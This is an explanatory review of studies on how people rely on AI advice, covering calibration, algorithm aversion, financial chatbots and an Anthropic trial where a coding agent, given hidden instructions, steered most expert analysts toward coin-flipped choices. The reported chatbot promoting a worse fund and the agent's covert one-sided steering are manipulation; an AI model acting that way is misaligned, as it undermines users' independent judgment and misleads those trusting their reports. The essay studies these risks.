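People may overrate a chatbot because its text is a poor guide to its accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer. In the paper's illustrative example, a model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but a person who reads its explanation is 95% sure the answer is right. The difference between people's confidence and the model's is the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is how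 much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The experiments included 301 people and three language models. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and the researchers expected them to judge the explanations more by content than by prior knowledge. The experiments therefore show how easily explanations can mislead people without domain skill, but not whether they would also mislead experts.

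The size of the overestimate also depends on the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who reasonably expected better answers would look overconfident on these questions. This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because someone who expects too much of a model overall can still notice which answers look doubtful.

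### People who overrate their own ability

Overrating one's own ability does not necessarily lead to overreliance, and may make people rely on AI less. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logic questions before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of every six questions. After the first six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their scores had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated accurately.

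Rejecting good advice can put someone in the overconfident group even if they were no more confident to begin with, so this result may not show that people who think too highly of themselves ignore good advice. Participants estimated their final scores after they had received the advice. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four questions right. One accepted good advice and got five right, so the researchers count them as underestimating. The other rejected it and got three right, so they count as overestimating.

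The researchers also tested a tutorial in which people answered four questions and learned which ones they had got wrong, and why. Among those who had misjudged their first scores, estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 in a second set of six questions after it. However, people with unusually lucky or unlucky first scores were more likely to be in this group, and their next scores would tend to be closer to their estimates even without a tutorial. The before-and-after comparison included only people who had received the tutorial, so it cannot separate the tutorial's effect from that of chance.

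More worryingly, people who had underestimated themselves did worse after the tutorial, and their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made them overconfident or put them off the AI. But people who underestimate their scores have often just done unusually well, so some of the fall was to be expected here too. In the second set of questions, people with and without the tutorial did not differ significantly in accuracy.

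### Perceived expertise and conflicting advice

People's beliefs about their own expertise can affect how much they rely on advice, even when its quality stays the same. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions and an AI whose advice was always sound. The AI advised some participants on every decision. For others, it withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions, and these participants knew that it would advise selectively.

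Compared with constant advice, selective advice increased acceptance among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance and tended to reduce it among those who did not. The self-described experts accepted less of the constant advice over time. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so they were not reacting to known mistakes. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own.

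Rejecting sound advice is underreliance, so this experiment does not show that self-described experts would catch bad advice. It does show why researchers should measure skill by unaided accuracy instead of asking people how expert they are. Self-described experts may follow less advice simply because they trust themselves more.

AI advice can also lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. Participants predicted how much money another player had given them, then saw what the researchers called an AI estimate, which was deliberately set above or below their prediction. Their confidence fell after they saw it, especially if they rejected it. Confidence may have risen in the film experiments because people did not have to commit to an answer before seeing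 the AI's, and many probably had none for it to contradict. Soleimanof and Neufeld had no group without advice, so confidence might have fallen anyway.

The experiment also suggests that good calibration helps people decide when to take advice. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among poorly calibrated participants. This is some evidence for the skill explanation, although moving towards the advice was not necessarily a mistake.

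### A missing skill or an effect of AI?

The film experiments show that AI can distort confidence in most users, including people who would have judged themselves reasonably well without it. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, so the groups should have been about equally good at self-assessment. A few unusually gullible people could not have produced the averages in Study 2. Unpaid participants with AI declined so few questions that more than nine in ten must have answered all six. They asked for advice on an average of 5.44 questions, so at least four in five must have asked on four or more.

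AI does not worsen self-assessment on every task, though. On the law-school problems, ChatGPT raised people's estimates of their scores by about as much as it raised the scores, so they remained as overconfident as people without it. On the film questions, where the AI was usually wrong, it raised people's confidence but lowered their accuracy, so their calibration worsened. People became more confident in both cases, apparently because they expected the AI to be right.

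Many people seem to assess themselves poorly on the law-school problems without AI, and some people are better than others at knowing when to trust themselves. But neither the film experiments nor the law-school studies tested the same people's calibration with and without AI, so they cannot show whether people who judge themselves well alone are harder for AI to mislead.

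## Whether people follow AI advice more than human advice

The film experiments had no human adviser for comparison, and people also follow wrong advice from friends, colleagues and experts. To show that people defer to machines in particular, researchers have to give everyone the same advice but tell some that it comes from an AI and others that it comes from a person.

Suppose people working alone get 60 of 100 questions right. With wrong advice from a person they get 48 right, and with the same wrong advice from an AI they get 42. Of the 18 points lost with the AI, 12 would have been lost with a human adviser too, and only the other 6 come from the belief that the adviser is a machine. A researcher who tested only the AI would wrongly attribute all 18 to it. If both groups had scored 42, people would still be following too much wrong advice, but not because they defer more to machines.

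Even those 6 points might not reflect a bias, because someone who expects an AI to be more accurate than a stranger has a reason to follow it more. A strict test would also give both advisers the same record of accuracy, which few experiments do.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues published the best-known evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice from machines. Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They also found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate.

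The result for professionals is evidence against the idea that everyone, including experts, defers to machines. But it doesn't show that expertise protects people from overreliance, because these experts rejected advice that would have helped them. The radiologists who gave too little weight to an AI's predictions made a similar mistake.

Later experiments identified conditions that favour one result or the other. *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers to Detect Deepfake News?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised 2026) describes work by Castelo and colleagues in which aversion was stronger on subjective tasks than on objective ones. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or other people. People were more likely to respond to the advice at all when it was labelled as coming from an AI. But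 Zheng and colleagues found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on peers when making numerical estimates.

How advisers are labelled can matter as much as the task. Hou and Jung (2021), cited in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), argue that changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm can reverse the result. For example, people have good reason to treat advice from "an expert" differently from advice from "another participant", even though both are human.

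*Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* suggests that advice experiments rarely find aversion because few tell participants that the algorithm is good but imperfect. The researchers created what they considered the best conditions for aversion, but participants still relied more on the algorithm.

### What people prefer and what they do with money

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) reports two investment experiments, with 138 and 578 participants, that tested whether people who distrust AI ignore its advice. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one). They then played an investment game with real payoffs. In each of 32 rounds (26 in the second experiment), they chose an amount to invest, saw advice from either an AI or a human, and made a final choice.

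In Musso and Kappes's first experiment, people slightly preferred humans, with an average preference of 56.78. However, Musso and Kappes found no difference in the weight people gave to human and AI advice. The average weight was 0.43, so people moved a little less than halfway towards the adviser's figure. The second experiment replicated these results.

By 2026, Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, had reported three such studies with more than 1,250 people in total. Participants again said they preferred human advisers, but human and AI advice influenced them about equally.

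People who strongly preferred either human or AI advisers gave more weight to advice from the kind they preferred, but a mild preference had little influence on behaviour. The conclusion in the abstract of *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that preference and the use of advice are independent is therefore too strong.

One reason is that the preference scale has people compare advisers, while the game gives them advice from only one. Someone who would trust a human adviser slightly more than an AI may still think the AI's advice is worth using. Musso and Kappes found that people's intention to take advice from a given source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did.

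People in this game gave equal weight to AI and human advice, which is evidence against a special deference to AI but does not show that they relied on either adviser appropriately. The analysis also controlled for financial literacy. This makes the two advisers easier to compare, but it does not show whether people who knew more about finance were better at resisting bad advice.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports a wider gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments with real payoffs and 1,176 participants, people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

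If so, participants may have followed ChatGPT more because they found its advice better suited to them, since ChatGPT and the professional each produced their own recommendations. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when participants could watch how their investments were doing. A sound investment can lose money in the short term, so short-term results may have distracted people from the quality of the advice.

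Surveys about imagined decisions can give a different impression from paid experiments. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) describes a study that asked 3,600 people in the United States to imagine receiving stock-market advice from human experts, an AI, or humans working with AI. They preferred human forecasts, although their trust in AI depended on who they were and what they already knew about it. The paid experiments suggest that people's preference for an adviser is a poor guide to how far they would follow an AI's advice once they had it.

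### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Chatbots can be more persuasive than human advisers, even though the two had equal influence in an investment game. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse one, the share who chose the better fund fell by almost 30 points. Paid human advisers also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

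The fall of almost 30 points is a clear sign of overreliance, because many of these people would have chosen the better fund without the chatbot. That fund was better whatever the market did, so they did not need to predict the market to avoid the mistake. Describing the chatbot as the bank's own and disclosing that the bank could profit from the choice did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence (University of Bayreuth, 2026).

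This experiment measures the chatbot's overall persuasiveness, including the effect of what it wrote. To find out how much of its advantage came from being a machine, the researchers would have to show people the chatbot's messages under a human name and the human advisers' messages under an AI's name.

### Students who relied on ChatGPT more than on one another

Fu and Hanaki compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from other students and, later, from experts. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) and some by both. They estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw another estimate, and could then revise their own. The estimate they saw came from either ChatGPT running GPT-4 or another student in the same group, whose first estimate was used.

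The main experiment, in 2023 and 2024, had 87 students. Another 133 took part in 2025, when Fu and Hanaki added advice from linguists and from students in the earlier sessions. The table gives the accuracy of the advice as 100 minus its average error in percentage points. Answering 50 every time would give an accuracy of about 60.

| Adviser | Year | Weight of advice | Accuracy of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
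| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.592 | 72.1 |
| Student in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.326 | 71.9 |
| Linguist | 2025 | 0.551 | 69.2 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.505 | 72.2 |
| Student in an earlier session | 2025 | 0.322 | 71.6 |

In the main experiment, students gave ChatGPT's advice almost twice the weight of other students' advice, even though the two were about equally accurate on average. Students did not know how accurate either adviser was, so they must have judged the advice by their expectations and by how plausible each estimate looked. Those who expected an adviser to do well at the task relied more on that adviser.

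Students could give ChatGPT more weight than a fellow student without giving ChatGPT too much. Their own first estimates scored about 71, roughly the same as the advice. Their pay depended on the squared error, and when two estimates have the same average squared error, the best fixed weight on each is 0.5. By this rough standard, students gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight and one another much too little. People commonly underweight advice from others. In a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, cited by Fu and Hanaki, people on average gave advice substantially less than equal weight.

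Students' accuracy also improved more with advice from ChatGPT (from 70.3 to 73.4) than with advice from other students (from 71.3 to 72.7). People who are too attached to their own first guess can benefit from an adviser they take more seriously, as long as the advice is good. When the advice was poor, ChatGPT's was less likely than a student's to improve the final estimate.

The results for linguists complicate any claim that people defer to machines in particular. In 2025, students gave linguists' advice more weight than ChatGPT's, although the linguists' advice was the least accurate of all. Fu and Hanaki caution against comparing the linguists' accuracy with the others', because the linguists, unlike the students, received no reward for accurate estimates. But the participants did not know this, and they seem to have deferred to the linguists' reputation for expertise.

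Students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in 2025 than in the main experiment, and Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI had changed in the meantime. The 2025 students used ChatGPT more often, so they may have known more about its mistakes. But different students took part each time, and many other things could have changed.

### The same advice under a different label

The Osaka students saw different estimates from different advisers, so their results do not isolate the effect of the label. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) comes closer, using a game about trusting another player. In the design that Schreck and colleagues described the year before, a player with, say, £10 can keep it or give it all to a partner. The partner receives triple the amount, £30, and either returns half or keeps it all. The player gains on average by handing over the money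 only if the chance that the partner will return £15 is more than two-thirds.

In one round, the player receives a recommendation based on the partner's past choices. Some players learn that it comes from an expert and others that it comes from an AI. Because the players have no experience with the adviser, the researchers expected them to reject at least the most counterintuitive advice. Another group gets the same information about the partner but no advice, which shows what people would choose on their own.

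Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. Players in the study's game followed the advice even when it contradicted both the information they had and their own assessment. They often lost money as a result, and their choices also harmed others. This is strong evidence for a tendency to defer, because players who had reached a different conclusion had already done the thinking that a careless user skips. Some may still have believed that an AI could find a pattern in their partner's behaviour that they had missed.

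The effect may not be robust. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis, used a simplified version of the game in which people received advice from ChatGPT in half the trials and from another participant in the rest. Neither the source of the advice nor time pressure significantly affected how often people took it. Each person saw both advisers, so some may have noticed the comparison and tried to treat the two alike. A non-significant result also does not rule out a small effect.

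Labels can affect some people more than others even if they hardly change the average. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, and gave them guidance labelled as coming from either humans or an AI. The guidance was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among people who received guidance labelled as AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. They found no such pattern among people who received guidance labelled as human.

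The face experiment's result differs from that of the investment games, where only strong preferences mattered. The two results are compatible because the investment games measured how far people moved towards advice, while the face experiment measured how well they could still tell right answers from wrong ones. It also measured attitudes to AI rather than a preference between advisers. The experiment did not randomly assign those attitudes, so people who like AI may differ in other ways. But if they were generally worse at recognising faces, they should also have done worse with human guidance.

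### Advice that matches a stereotype

People can rely on advice selectively in ways that average measures of deference don't show. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments on public-sector decisions, with 605 to 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, and they did not follow its advice more than equivalent advice from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

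Suppose an algorithm wrongly labels equal numbers of people from two ethnic groups as high-risk. One official accepts half of the wrong labels in each group. Another accepts 70% in the group reputed to be risky and 30% in the other. Both officials follow half of the wrong advice, so a study that measures only the average would find them equally deferential. But the second official is partly using the algorithm to confirm an existing belief, and does more harm to one group.

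Neither a lack of skill nor a general tendency to defer fully explains selective adherence. An official who rejects 70% of the wrong labels in one group evidently has some ability to spot them and some willingness to disagree with the algorithm, but is not ready to apply the same scrutiny to labels in both groups. A course on how algorithms fail or a warning against trusting machines may not change that. The stereotype also made a difference when the advice came from a human expert, so the problem is not specific to automation.

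The pattern did not appear in the last and largest experiment, whose participants were Dutch civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal in the Netherlands, over the authorities' discriminatory use of an algorithm to check childcare benefits, had made officials more aware of the danger. If so, people can learn to resist selective adherence, but the experiment did not vary what the officials knew about the scandal.

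### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of human adviser. In Osaka in 2025, students doing the same task gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than a fellow student's but less than a linguist's. Researchers would have reported algorithm appreciation from the first comparison alone and algorithm aversion from the second. The adviser's description can also affect the result. In the nine-country aircraft experiment, people changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst but preferred the AI when both advisers were still in testing.

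Closeness to an adviser, as well as the adviser's expertise, affects whose advice people prefer. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes research in which people generally preferred investment advice from their romantic partner to advice from an AI. The most important factor was feeling that the adviser cared about their financial well-being, ahead of the adviser's ability to analyse data. Giving the AI a name reduced the difference. A name does not make an AI more accurate, so people can become more willing to accept its advice for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

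The task affects what people expect from a machine. Students may reasonably think that one language model is good at recognising text from another. In an investment game, the right amount to invest depends partly on how much risk a person wants to take, which a human or AI adviser may not know. Given Castelo and colleagues' distinction between objective and subjective tasks, we would therefore expect the advantage for AI to be larger in the Osaka experiment than in the investment games, and it was. But the two sets of experiments also used different human advisers, so the task may not be the reason for the difference.

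People sometimes favour AI no more in their behaviour than in their stated preferences. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large savings bank to give customers investment advice from either AI alone or AI and a human together. According to HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), customers found the advice more persuasive when a human was involved, because they felt more comfortable with the decision. In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, by contrast, adding a human did not increase reliance on the algorithm. Bank customers may value dealing with a person when their savings are at stake, whereas participants in a short experiment have less reason to care about this.

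None of these comparisons shows whether people with more domain skill are less affected by an AI label when the advice is wrong. Logg and colleagues came closest by comparing professional forecasters with lay people, but the professionals lost accuracy by discounting good advice. A direct test would give skilled and unskilled people the same wrong answers, attribute them at random to an AI or to a person with the same track record, and compare how many of their own correct answers each group gave up under each label. If people defer to machines in particular, even skilled people should give up more when the advice is labeled "AI".

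## Professional analysts working with an AI agent

Researchers can plant an error only in a question that has a right answer, and many questions in professional work don't have one. An analyst deciding how to measure a programme's success may have two sound options, and the choice depends on experience and priorities. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make such decisions themselves. An agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code, so it encounters many of these decisions.

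In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial at Anthropic, which makes the agent they used. The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a programme or treatment.

### A farming cooperative and four decisions

The analysts evaluated an advisory service that an invented farming cooperative, Greenfields, offered its members. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the task in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). About 40% of members had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it. The board would extend it if productivity rose by about 3% to 4%, but did not define productivity, so the analysts had to choose between crop yield per hectare and crop yield per unit of operating cost.

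Suppose a farm harvests 5 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000. On the service's advice it buys more fertiliser, and the next year it harvests 5.3 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,050. Its yield per hectare has risen by 6%, well above the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar has risen by only about 1%, well below it. Both measures are reasonable, but they lead to opposite recommendations. Yield per hectare suits a board that wants more food from the same land, and yield per dollar suits a board that worries about its members' costs.

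The analysts faced three more decisions of this kind. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or per operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82% |
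| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in enrolled farms with the change in unenrolled farms over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and corrects for other differences between them.

The analysts worked with Claude Code, a coding agent. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know about the coin flips. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up its favoured option when the analysis reached that decision and to make the best case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted the favoured option.

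### How far the coin flips decided the analysis

Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip matches a person's own preference half the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (95% interval: 60 to 83).

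The two figures describe the same result. If the agent determines 72 of 100 decisions and the analysts make the other 28 as they would have anyway, about half of those 28 will match the agent's option by chance, for a total of about 86 matches (72 + 14).

The analysts usually had no stated view to give up. The German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that on 77% of decisions, the agent named its preference before the analyst took a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

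Analysts had already stated a preference in 38 of about 200 cases. When the agent then argued for the other option, they switched 60% of the time, which is the trial's deference rate. When the agent agreed with them, they changed their minds only 6% of the time, so ordinary second thoughts explain little of the switching. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 percentage points. The deference rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 80% if the agent opposed about half of the 38 stated views.

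新智元 reports that one of these analysts spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued against two of the plan's decisions. The analyst told the agent to use its own recommendation.

Forming a view first seems to have helped somewhat. Assuming the agent agreed with the stated views half the time, analysts who stated a view first chose its option about 77% of the time, compared with about 88% on the other decisions. But the researchers did not randomly assign analysts to state a view first, and people who volunteer an opinion may hold it more firmly.

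The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.069). The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for that was weaker (23 points, p = 0.110). With about 25 people in each randomly assigned group, the trial could reliably detect only much larger effects.

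By the time the analysts reached the recommendation, however, the earlier decisions had largely determined it. Each decision could move an analyst's estimate by several percentage points, and the analyst could then compare that estimate with the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The exact figure is uncertain with so few people, but it is plausible that an agent can influence a recommendation it never mentions by influencing the choice of measure.

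According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before collecting data stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The 72-point effect is so large that another reasonable analysis would probably not remove it, but the late registration matters more for the borderline results on the final recommendation.

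### Influence without error

The 86% figure is not a rate of overreliance, because both options were defensible. An analyst who saw no strong reason to prefer either measure of productivity lost nothing by accepting the agent's choice. The coin flips let the researchers measure the agent's influence without deciding which answer was right, but because neither answer was wrong, the trial cannot show that this influence made anyone's analysis worse.

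Analysts who used the agent may even have done better work than those who didn't. Reviewers who did not know which analysts had used it found serious flaws in method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without AI and 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in flaws, even with only 11 people working without AI. But 新智元 reports that those 11 had chosen to work that way, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or motivation.

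If the agent did prevent those mistakes, the analysts had good reason to rely on it for code and calculations, but that was no reason to adopt its preference for one measure of productivity, which came from a coin flip. They could not have known about the coin flip, though, and someone who has just watched an agent write sound code may reasonably expect its other opinions to be sound too.

The harm from such influence may appear only when many people use the same agent. KIberblick describes a check in which the agent, with no assigned preferences, chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So in ordinary use, the agent would push most analysts in the same direction.

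Without an agent, two analysts choosing independently and at random between two options would agree on all four decisions about 6% of the time. If they used agents with the same preferences and followed them at the rates in the trial, they would agree on all four about a third of the time. A board that commissioned two reports might take the agreement as confirmation, even though much of it came from the agents. IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, including in AI safety research.

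The trial also had no human adviser for comparison. The first number or proposal people encounter tends to pull their later judgements towards it, an effect Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 as anchoring. A confident colleague who spoke first and argued for one option might therefore have influenced the analysts just as much. The result shows that experts yield to an agent's arguments, but it doesn't show that they do so because the arguments come from a machine.

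The agent was also more one-sided than an ordinary assistant might be. The researchers, quoted in KIberblick, explain that it worked by "making the case for only one option" and rarely said why a competent analyst might choose the other. They suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but the trial did not test either remedy.

### How the analysts explained their choices

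After the task, the analysts answered questions about why they had chosen each option, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

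These answers do not prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence. An analyst persuaded by a colleague to measure yield per hectare will normally justify the choice with the colleague's argument, without naming the colleague. If the argument is good and the analyst now accepts it, the explanation is honest. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

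The answers show that a reader cannot detect the agent's influence from the analyst's explanation. Analysts' confidence didn't reveal it either, much as in the film experiments. Those who sided with the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who resisted at least once. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why each choice fits the question and how the alternatives would change the conclusion.

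People give similar accounts when no AI is involved. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and undergraduates valued properties after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. Although the estate agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, the asking prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

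### Could the trial have detected an effect of experience?

Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a substantial difference between experts and novices, so this result is not strong evidence that both share a general tendency to defer.

Suppose the researchers divide the analysts into a more experienced half and a less experienced half, with 25 people in each. Each person makes four decisions. The margin of error for the difference between the halves is then:

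95% margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ *n*)

Here 0.86 is the share of decisions on which people followed the agent, 0.14 is the share on which they did not, and *n* is the number of independent decisions in each half. If each person's decisions are independent of one another, *n* is 100 and the margin is about 10 percentage points. If each person either always follows the agent or never does, their four decisions give no more information than one, so *n* is 25 and the margin is about 19 points.

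The published interval for the agent's overall effect, 60 to 83 points, suggests a margin near the lower end of that range. The interval corresponds to about 6 points either way for the 86% figure. A comparison between two halves of a sample is twice as uncertain as the average for the whole, so the margin for experience would be about 12 points.

If the less experienced half followed the agent on 91% of decisions and the more experienced half on 81%, the experienced analysts would be resisting it about twice as often, on 19% of decisions instead of 9%. Most people would call that a meaningful benefit of experience, yet a trial of this size would miss it more often than not. The true gap would have to be about 16 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With an average of 86%, the largest possible gap between two equal halves is 28 points, which would require every less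 experienced analyst to follow the agent every time.

The analysts were also too similar in skill for a good test. All had passed a test of causal inference and could program in Python or R, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, leaving about five who rated themselves lower. Just under a third had two years' experience or less, but even they were professionals. The mammogram study found its clearest difference between radiologists with a few months' experience reading mammograms and those with about a decade, and the analyst trial had no comparable novices.

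Years of work and degrees may also have been a poor measure of skill. The 11 people who worked without AI came from the same screened pool, and more than half of them made serious mistakes, so ability may have varied widely among qualified analysts. As with the radiologists, the quality of each person's unaided work would have been a better measure.

Even a perfect measure of statistical skill might not have predicted resistance to the agent's choice. The skill explanation concerns errors that people fail to spot, and this trial contained none. A good statistician would recognise that both options were defensible and might accept the agent's for that reason. Knowledge of farming, rather than statistics, could have helped, but the participants lacked it. An agricultural economist, for example, might already have a firm view on whether land or money is the scarcer resource.

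The null result therefore does little to resolve the dispute about skill. The trial shows that professional training does not prevent an agent from determining choices that experts regard as their own, but it leaves open whether more expert people are equally easy to influence.

### Experts who check an agent's work

Experts may behave differently when the agent makes a real mistake. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud as they used the same agent on the same task. The group included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, so it covered a wider range of relevant skill than the analyst trial.

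The participants had 30 minutes for a test that a large American software company had used to hire data scientists. They had to build a model to predict which employees would leave their jobs. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to find a substitute.

When Ma and colleagues simply gave the instructions to an agent, it produced a circular solution. For example, an agent might label everyone who works short hours and attends few meetings as having left, then train a model to predict departures from hours and meetings. Because the model only has to reproduce the agent's own rule, it can appear more than 90% accurate without revealing anything about who actually leaves.

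Experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and examined the agent's output. Novices more often handed over important decisions and had difficulty judging the results. People who gave the agent more of the work tended to have more complete notebooks, but also a higher risk of an invalid solution. Experts tended to finish less. This fits the skill explanation, since people who knew the subject seem to have known where to look.

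But looking closely did not guarantee a sound solution. Of the 20 notebooks participants submitted, 11 contained the circular reasoning. Five of the others had no trained model and so could not have contained it. Among the 15 with a model, the error rate was 73%. Experts completed less, so some may have avoided the mistake only because they ran out of time. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test, which is appropriate for a sample of 20.

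Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the task less demanding, but reviewers rated their notebooks neither higher nor lower. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they remained.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is less direct but has a far larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

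| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Trouble meant a failed test, an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The comparisons account for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

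The link between expertise and success is partly built into the expertise rating. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so people who catch and fix mistakes will count as more expert and will also recover from trouble more often. The rating and most of the evidence of success also came from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more knowledgeable.

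Recovering from a visible failure also differs from resisting wrong advice. When a test fails, everyone can see that something is wrong, and experts have the advantage of knowing what to try next. Overreliance is most dangerous when nothing fails, as with the circular model that appeared accurate. The usage data are stronger evidence that expertise helps people direct an agent than that it helps them notice a convincing mistake.

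Still, the pattern may help explain the null result in the analyst trial. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, and gains beyond that were modest. If resistance to an agent follows a similar curve, a trial that recruited only qualified professionals would show little difference among them, even though they all did better than novices would.

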